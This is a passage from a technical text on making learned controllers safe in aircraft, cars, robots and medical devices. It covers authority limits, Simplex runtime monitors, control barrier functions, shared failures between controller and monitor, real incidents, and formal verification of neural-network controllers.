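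An authority limit restricts how far or how fast a controller can move something. The ten-number network from the first section commands 22 degrees nose down when the aircraft is 200 metres too low. If the autopilot could move the nose by only 3 degrees, a pilot or a second controller would have more time to correct the mistake. But 3 degrees nose down would still fly the aircraft into the ground if it lasted long enough, and a correct controller may need more than 3 degrees to climb out of a strong downdraught. A limit on each command also does little to stop repeated commands from adding up, as happened with the original MCAS.

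Flight-envelope protection limits the aircraft's motion rather than the controller's commands. In an Airbus A320, computers normally keep the bank angle within 67 degrees, the load between −1 and 2.5 times gravity, and the wing below its stalling angle, however hard the pilot pulls the sidestick. The Boeing 777 has softer limits. Its controls become heavier near the edge of the envelope, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it. This could save an aircraft in an emergency the designers did not foresee, but giving a learned controller the same freedom would defeat the purpose of the limits, because its errors could also take the aircraft past them.

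These protections need working sensors. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers turned off the stall protection and handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

Some nuclear reactors have physical limits that work without sensors. In April 1986, engineers at EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho, cut the power to the main coolant pumps while the reactor was at full output and its automatic shutdown was disabled. The core expanded as it heated up, so more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died away without anyone moving a control rod. Few other machines have this kind of physical safeguard; an aircraft's aerodynamics, for example, don't steer it away from a hillside.

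Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a medical pump that delivers morphine when a patient presses a button after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be certifiably safe whatever the patient does. Manufacturers usually achieve this with a fixed dose and a lockout period between doses. At 1 milligram per dose and one dose every eight minutes, the patient can receive at most 8 milligrams in an hour, even by pressing the button constantly.

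Automated insulin delivery systems, which read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust a pump, use similar caps. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads too high when the true level is a healthy 120. If the cap allows one unit more than the person needs, glucose falls to about 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. Three units too many could be fatal. But the same person may need three extra units after a large meal, so a cap that makes the sensor error survivable also prevents correct treatment. This is one reason most systems still ask the user to enter meals.

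Every fixed limit must be tight enough to contain an error made at the worst moment and loose enough to allow the most demanding correct action. These requirements conflict to some degree, and a designer can reduce the conflict by letting the limit depend on the machine's current state.

### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, proposed such a design in 2001 in an article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It is known as Simplex, and it combines a complex controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. With a learned controller, each control cycle works as follows:

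1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. A runtime monitor, which is a separate function that checks the controller during operation, predicts the state the machine would reach if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether a fallback controller, the simple and verified one, could still avoid harm from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
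5. The learned controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the range of states from which recovery is possible. The extra margin keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

Sha explains the principle with an example in which engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they stop it from adding, deleting or altering items, check in a single pass that its result is in order, and run the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The output is then always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

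A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The monitor therefore rejects only commands that could put the machine beyond recovery. With the ten-number network, a monitor for ground collisions would let the nose drop while the aircraft was high enough to recover, and step in near the ground. The aircraft would still leave its assigned height, and it could hit another aircraft unless the monitor checked for that too.

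This design helps certification by moving the most rigorous work from the learned controller to the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, which can be conventional software with traceable requirements. Aviation already uses similar designs. Sha points out that a Level A autopilot takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system too complex to certify above Level C. He also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747. He says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

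The argument holds only if faults in the learned controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback controller, for example by overwriting their memory. Both must also finish their work in time, and the fallback controller must function correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In this research agenda, the models help with perception and planning but do not directly control the machine.

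### Safe sets and the barrier condition

The safe set consists of the states from which the fallback controller can still avoid harm. Engineers describe it with a function *h*(*x*), which assigns a number to each state *x* of the machine. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the safe set is every *x* for which

*h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to a theorem that Nagumo published in the 1940s. The safe set consists of the states where a function *h* is zero or positive. If *h* is smooth and does not level off at the edge of the set, a machine that starts in the set stays there exactly when *h* never decreases at the edge. This condition applies only at the edge, so it would allow a car to approach the edge at full speed if it could change direction there instantly.

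The barrier condition extends the theorem to the interior. In every state, there must be some available command *u* for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with *h*. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, with a constant γ. If γ is 1 per second, *h* can lose at most 63% of its value in any one second, and it never reaches zero. On the edge, the condition is the same as Nagumo's. If a gust pushes the machine out of the set, *h* becomes negative, the right-hand side becomes positive, and the condition requires a command that brings the machine back.

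A monitor can use the barrier condition to decide when to switch to the fallback controller. It can also act as a filter that leaves the learned controller's command *k*(*x*) unchanged if it satisfies the condition and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does. The filter that Ames and colleagues describe chooses the command *u* that minimises ½‖*u* − *k*(*x*)‖² subject to the condition.

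Finding *h* is the hard part. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller can keep a machine inside a bounded set with a suitably smooth edge, the function describing that set meets the barrier condition. But someone must first find such a set, accounting for physical limits such as braking force and rudder angle. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) studies cases in which no suitable function can exist. In practice, small changes in the measured state near the edge can also switch a filter's constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators, and the filter may fail to compute an acceptable command in time.

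### A worked example with brakes

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s² but take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor acts. During the delay it travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres, and it then needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore act while the obstacle is still at least 43.3 metres away. For any distance *d* and speed *v*,

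*h* = *d* − 0.5*v* − *v*²/12.

A Simplex switch would leave the learned controller in control until *h* fell to zero, then brake fully. A filter would step in earlier and more gently. The following figures assume that the brakes respond at once and treat the half-second allowance as a safety margin. With γ = 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s may hold its speed until the obstacle is 63.3 metres away. If it is still travelling at that speed at 53.3 metres, it must brake by at least 2.6 m/s², and at 43.3 metres by at least 5.2 m/s². A smaller γ would start the braking sooner, which gives a smoother ride but slows traffic more often for obstacles that the learned controller would have avoided anyway.

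If the sensor reads 10 metres too far, the monitor acts when the reading is 43.3 metres but the obstacle is only 33.3 metres away. After the delay, 23.3 metres are left, and the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3), or about 11 m/s (39 km/h). The formula simplifies to √(2 × 6 × 10), so as long as the car has time to brake, the impact speed depends on the sensor error and the braking rate but not on the initial speed. An error of 1 metre still leads to an impact at 3.5 m/s.

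An error in the assumed braking has a similar effect. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s if the monitor acts at 43.3 metres, even with a perfect sensor.

If the designers know that the reading can be up to 10 metres too high, they can make the monitor act at an indicated 53.3 metres. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) covers the general problem of making barrier conditions robust to uncertain state estimates. However, the extra margin applies even when the reading is exact, so the car will sometimes brake unnecessarily. The margin also works only if the error stays within the assumed bound.

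### Monitors in flight

The best-known runtime monitor in aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, protects against pilots' errors. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, it recovered the F-16 of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and was diving at supersonic speed. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

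The system's designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system acts later than an alert pilot would, because pilots would switch off one that interfered with low flying. The monitor does not depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it could protect against a neural network's errors in the same way. The number of saves shows that the system is useful, but does not measure the share of impending collisions it prevents.

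The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and hand control back to its crew when a flight exceeds preset limits. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, controllers trained partly by reinforcement learning flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Two safety pilots were on board and, according to DARPA, never had to disengage the learned controller during the dogfights. Between flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The trials showed that a learned controller can fly demanding manoeuvres with these safeguards, but 21 flights with changing software and two human monitors provide little evidence about error rates.

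Garmin Autoland is a certified fallback controller for light aircraft, first approved by the FAA on the Piper M600 in 2020. It takes over if a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on factors including weather, fuel and runway length, announces the plan by radio, lands, and shuts down the engine. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure and landed automatically near Denver. According to the operator, the pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on. A car's fallback controller can often brake to a halt, but an aircraft's has to fly to a runway and land without a pilot, so even the "simple" controller is a large system.

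ASTM International, a standards body, published a standard practice for this kind of design, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It describes how a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can limit the behaviour of a complex function that developers have not assured to the usual level. An applicant can propose using the practice to show compliance, but the authority still has to accept the monitor's conditions and the recovery functions for the particular aircraft.

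### Making the monitor less restrictive

A monitor that steps in too early wastes the learned controller's abilities. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this waste on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path. They used two fallback controllers, a slow one that could recover from more states and a faster one. They calculated each controller's safe states in advance for different path curvatures. During operation, the monitor considered only the curvatures just ahead, so the safe set could be larger than if it had to hold for every possible bend.

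The first tests used the same simplified equations as the proof. In 1,000 simulated runs for each arrangement, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both fallback controllers available, the monitor stepped in at an average deviation of 0.44 metres, a small gain over the 0.39 or 0.41 metres with only one.

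The physical robot did not behave like the equations, so the monitor had to look further ahead than in the first tests. In those tests, one control cycle, or 0.05 seconds, was enough. On the real robot, the same setting led to deviations of up to 11.4 metres. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead worked with either fallback controller alone, but the robot still crossed the limit three times when the monitor could switch between them. Every combination stayed within the limit only at 0.75 seconds, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. The proof was valid for the model, but engineers had to find the margin needed on the real robot by experiment.

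Jäger and colleagues then put a neural network in control, trained to imitate a person driving the robot. The monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run. Three successful runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, by the calculation used earlier for simulator crews.

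*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor for driverless cars that detects obstacles by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It starts from a detection method guaranteed to find any obstacle above a certain height. That height increases with distance, so the guarantee holds only at speeds from which the car can stop in time. The original monitor cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, and it stops the car for anything close. When the researchers placed an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the simulated car completed its route in only one of ten runs.

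A second monitor also used one output of the neural network it was checking, the positions of the lane markings. With this monitor, the car eased off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane instead of braking to a halt, and it completed seven of ten runs without a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both monitors prevented a collision in every run, while the car hit it every time without a monitor. The experiments assume correct lane markings, stationary obstacles and working sensors.

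### Errors that controller and monitor share

The use of lane markings raises a question that applies to every monitor: how likely is it to be wrong at the same time as the controller? Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the two are independent, an error gets through at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

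or once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that 5% of the controller's errors also blind the monitor, perhaps because low sun has dazzled a camera that both depend on. The rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or about once in 200,000 hours, which is some 50 times worse.

Improving the monitor in other respects hardly helps, because the rate would still be 5 × 10⁻⁶ even if the monitor caught all of the remaining 95%. Meeting the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition would require the monitor to miss no more than one in 100,000 of the controller's errors for any reason, including shared causes.

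The classic evidence about shared errors comes from software written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. The method relies on independently written programs also failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions of a program that processed radar data for a missile-defence problem. Programmers at two universities wrote the versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs.

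Six of the versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem at the 99% confidence level.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the mistakes in a follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other versions had unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The researchers concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have reduced the shared failures much.

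Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. One experiment with one problem cannot establish how strongly failures are correlated elsewhere, but it does mean that an applicant cannot simply assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further and argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at the very low failure rates required of life-critical systems.

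The question has become practical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions from the same model could share even more mistakes than versions from 27 people, since they share the same training. The same concern applies when one neural network monitors another that learned from similar data.

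A monitor that works by a different method, such as measuring distances geometrically, is more likely to be independent, but Bansal and colleagues show how easily a designer can lose that independence. In their analysis, the monitor may use an output of the network only if that output neither feeds into the function being checked nor depends on it. If the monitor takes data from an earlier step, such as image preprocessing, one fault there can cause errors in both the monitor and the function, and the guarantee no longer holds.

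Lane detection passes Bansal and colleagues' test because it does not feed into obstacle detection, but this does not make the two statistically independent. One network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so heavy rain could spoil both at once. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that if both are wrong, the car is at greater risk than with the original monitor. Their guarantee excludes this case, which is logically consistent, but the assessor still has to find out how often it happens.

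A monitor can also miss an error because nobody designed it to check for that kind. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as driving into a restricted area or skipping a required checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and staying on the road detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car succeeded in 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission rules would still hold raised the success rate to 73%. It still let the car into restricted areas in 15% of runs, down from 31%. Entering an area that was closed because people were working there would be a safety failure, even if every manoeuvre looked safe.

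### False alarms and harmful fallbacks

A monitor that checks 20 times a second, like the one on the delivery robot, makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the fallback controller will take over needlessly about once every 14 hours. If the learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 720 needless interventions for every necessary one. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, but real false alarms tend to cluster. On the delivery robot, a sudden change in the planned path caused a false alarm.

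The machine will therefore intervene often, so the intervention has to be safe in ordinary conditions. Suppose one needless intervention in 100,000 causes a serious accident, such as a rear-end collision on a motorway. That adds 7 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, seven times the rate at which dangerous errors would get past the independent monitor in the earlier calculation. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real errors.

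Envelope protection has caused injuries by acting on false sensor data. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units sent false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers had a filter to ignore such spikes, but it failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down twice. At least 119 people were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts.

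The fallback can do harm even after a real emergency. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. As it did so, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

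The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs, but the system did not correctly identify or track her. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and not have driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

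Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, because a stationary car in a live lane can cause further crashes. It was dangerous in this case because there was a person under the car, and the car's description of its own state did not include that fact. No function *h*(*x*) can give the right answer if *x* omits a fact the answer depends on. Stopping and staying put would have been right here, but a car that always did so would be a hazard in a tunnel or on a railway crossing.

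### Situations with no safe state

Simplex works only if a safe state exists and the fallback controller can reach it. For a slow delivery robot, stopping is usually enough. An insulin pump can stop for an hour or two, but a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for much longer may become dangerously ill. A reactor that has just shut down still produces about 6% of its full heat and needs cooling for days. An aircraft over the ocean may be hours from a runway, so its fallback controller has to be reliable throughout, possibly with the same damaged sensors that caused the learned controller to fail.

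A machine can also leave the safe set without an error by its controller. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of the car in the braking example. At 20 m/s, *h* drops at once from well above zero to 15 − 43.3 = −28.3. The monitor brakes immediately, but the car still hits the pedestrian at 18 m/s because it covers most of the 15 metres before the brakes take effect. The barrier condition keeps a machine inside the safe set only if its surroundings change no faster than the model allows.

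To prevent this collision by braking alone, the car would have had to allow for someone appearing at the edge of the van, and pass it at no more than 10.7 m/s, or 39 km/h. If the pedestrian might step out only 5 metres ahead, the limit falls to 19 km/h. The manufacturer and the authority have to agree on a distance, and the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who appears closer than that.

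## Mathematical proofs about neural-network controllers

A runtime monitor blocks dangerous commands as they occur. For some networks, engineers can also prove before the machine ever runs that certain dangerous commands cannot occur. Such a proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tested. For a network *f*, it has the form

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*,

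where *X* is a region of inputs and *Y* a region of acceptable outputs. For the height-hold network from the first section, *X* could be "10 to 85 metres too low" and *Y* "any command except nose down". A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. It either finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

### Bounds on two neurons

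While the aircraft is too low, the second neuron of the height-hold network outputs zero, which leaves two:

*u* = 0.1 · max(0, *e*) − 0.3 · max(0, *e* − 60)

Engineers call a neuron of this kind a rectified linear unit (ReLU).

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each neuron can take. If *e* lies between 10 and 85, the first neuron outputs 10 to 85. The second receives −50 to 25, so it outputs 0 to 25. This gives a lower bound on the command of 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × 25 = −6.5 degrees and an upper bound of 0.1 × 85 = 8.5 degrees. Every real command lies within these bounds, but the range includes nose-down commands, so the calculation can't rule them out.

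The −6.5 can't happen, because the aircraft would have to be 10 metres low for one neuron and 85 metres low for the other. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Their verifier, ReluVal, reduces it by storing a neuron's value as a formula of the network's inputs. When a ReLU may be either on or off, a single linear formula can't give its exact value, so the verifier has to loosen its bounds or split the problem into cases.

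The split comes at 60 metres, where the second remaining neuron switches on. Below 60 metres, *u* = 0.1*e*, which lies between 1 and 6. Above it, *u* = 18 − 0.2*e*, which also stays between 1 and 6 up to 85 metres. The network therefore never commands nose down in the region. If the engineers extend the region to 100 metres, *u* falls to −2 at the far end, and the verifier returns *e* = 100 as a counterexample.

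Complete code coverage and held-out test data both missed this fault. But the verifier finds it only if someone writes a requirement that covers an aircraft more than 90 metres too low.

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could need 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified avionics. As an experiment, they compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

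Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the points they test. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to rule out such errors by proof. They showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. Their verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts with trial values that may violate the ReLU rule at some neurons and corrects these violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into cases only after repeated corrections, and it often needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

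These are some of the ten properties they checked:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar conditions: clear of conflict never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
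| Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left again | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The last counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 violations occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The developers later decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the requirement was wrong, and proving that the networks met it would have provided little evidence of safety.

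A year later, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and within four hours it proved a property on which Reluplex had timed out after five days.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, solved each of the first 45 in less than three seconds.

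The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds on graphics processors with case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on seven of the benchmarks show where the difficulties lie:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
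| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable, hard cases | Not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. All the problems about the largest network, VGG-16 with its 138 million parameters, were solved, while many about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters were not. A narrow input region leaves few neurons undecided even in a huge network, and some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel. The VGG-16 result is therefore weak evidence that a verifier could cover the whole operating domain of a much smaller controller.

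### From one command to a whole flight

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, because each turn changes the controller's next input. Engineers call this cycle of controller and machine the closed loop. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee must include the machine's dynamics.

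Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed-loop behaviour of the compressed networks that much of this research had used as a test case. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid and worked backwards from collisions. Where this failed to prove safety, they refined the grid until they found encounters that ended in collision even without the rounding. A set of networks can therefore satisfy many requirements on individual advisories and still let aircraft collide.

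Forward reachability analysis starts with a set of possible initial states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states at time *t* as all those the system can occupy at *t* after starting in the initial set. The verifier computes a set containing every command the network could give from the initial states, then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine could reach before the next command. It repeats this for the whole period of interest. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, no run of the model from the initial set can reach one during that period.

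Suppose that each degree of nose-up command lifts the aircraft one metre in a second, and that a downdraught costs it between 0 and 2 metres in the same second. If *w* is that loss, then

*e*(next) = *e* − *u* + *w*.

An aircraft that starts 20 to 40 metres low receives a command of 2 to 4 degrees. Plain interval arithmetic treats these two ranges as independent and puts the aircraft 16 to 40 metres low a second later. But an aircraft 40 metres low always receives 4 degrees, so the true range is 18 to 38 metres. After ten seconds the true range is still 20 metres wide, while the computed range has grown to 84. After eleven seconds the computed range extends past 60 metres, where the faulty neuron switches on, although the aircraft in the model never gets more than 40 metres low. Reachability tools are therefore designed to preserve the link between each state and the command it produces.

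The 2026 competition included a closed-loop problem about a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. The property uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that must keep falling if the drone is to return there. The verifiers had to check whether it keeps falling in 80 ring-shaped regions of states. Two tools solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 regions and finding a state where it fails in each of the other 12. These results apply to a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so a certification argument based on the 68 proofs would still need a bound on how far the real drone departs from the approximation.

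Some closed-loop requirements are also easy to meet. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car starts at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which then brakes at about 2 m/s². For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total. A car that held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 metres at the end. A proof of this property would therefore rule out a controller that accelerates too much, but would not show that the controller can brake when it needs to.

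### No formula for a pedestrian

Requirements about heights and distances are easy to write as formulas, but nobody can write down which combinations of a camera's brightness values show a pedestrian. This is largely why networks are trained to recognise pedestrians.

Researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take a test image *x* and show that the network gives the same label to every image *x*′ with

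‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ δ,

which means that no pixel differs by more than δ. This excludes a real danger, since tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. But a network that labels every picture "empty road" is perfectly robust and useless. Nor does a proof about one photograph cover the same pedestrian a step further to the left, because that moves far more than δ in many pixels.

Even this limited guarantee is hard to obtain. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers that were trained specifically to make proofs easier and that sort small colour pictures into ten categories. One network labels 84% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier can guarantee the correct label for 66% when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the corresponding network are 57% and 35%. These accuracies are too low for a safety-critical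 task such as detecting pedestrians.

A more ambitious approach replaces the camera with a generative network that draws the scene. In one competition benchmark, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can then check a requirement stated in terms of distance. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. A proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so if it never draws low sun on a wet road, the proof does not apply there. Testing is therefore still needed to compare the generator with real cameras.

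Engineers can also divide the problem. They could prove that a controller brakes in time whenever the measured distance is within 1 metre of the true distance, and test separately how often the perception system's error exceeds 1 metre. Testers can then check the perception system against a measurable requirement, at least for objects it detects. The proof does not cover the hardest case, a pedestrian the system never detects, so engineers have to rely entirely on testing or an independent monitor for that case.

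### When the machine departs from the model

The height-hold example assumes that a downdraught pushes the aircraft down at no more than 2 metres a second. The network would still work at 6, but at a steady 7 the aircraft drifts past 60 metres, the faulty neuron weakens the climb command, and the aircraft keeps sinking. It would crash even though the mathematics was correct, because the assumption about the downdraught no longer held. The delivery robot in the previous section had the same problem on a smaller scale, since a margin that worked in the equations failed on the real machine.

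The model can also include human behavior. The vertical collision-avoidance benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe assumes that the pilot follows each advisory until the climb rate complies. Its equations therefore take credit for the pilot's response, which needs the same evidence as any other assumption about a crew.

Defenders of formal methods can argue that every safety argument, including one based on simulator tests, relies on a model, and that a proof at least forces engineers to write down their assumptions. Engineers can widen the model to cover a range of winds, delays and sensor errors, and a runtime monitor can check some of those limits during operation. These measures only cover quantities that someone thought to include. Wider ranges also enlarge the reachable sets, eventually to the point where the verifier can no longer prove the system safe.

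A proof about a network may not hold on the computer that runs it. Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but processors round, and the result can depend on the order of additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding left Reluplex without a strict guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently once deployed, and they found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

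Those networks were deliberately built to mislead a verifier, and a manufacturer's own network is unlikely to have the same flaw by accident. Even so, a result that barely satisfies its limit could violate it after rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends modelling rounding correctly in both the verifier and the deployed software, or using quantized networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic. Either seems practical for a small controller on fixed avionics hardware, as does requiring a margin larger than the worst-case rounding error.

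### What a proof can carry in a certification argument

Proofs are most useful today for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities. For these networks, proofs can replace some of the evidence lost by using a learned controller. Engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, but a verifier can check whether the complete network satisfies a property that does trace to one, such as "never command nose down when the aircraft is 10 to 200 metres low".

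The aerospace company Collins supplied the component-life benchmark to help show certification authorities that a network has no unintended behaviour. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in it. The 17 counterexamples also help developers, because each is a specific input to investigate before certification.

A proof also makes it unnecessary to estimate a failure rate for the inputs it covers. The applicant still has to show that the requirements are the right ones and together cover the operating domain, and to show how often the machine will violate the proof's assumptions. If a sensor error outside the assumed range occurs once in 100,000 hours and can cause a catastrophe, even a perfect proof about the network does not bring the design close to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

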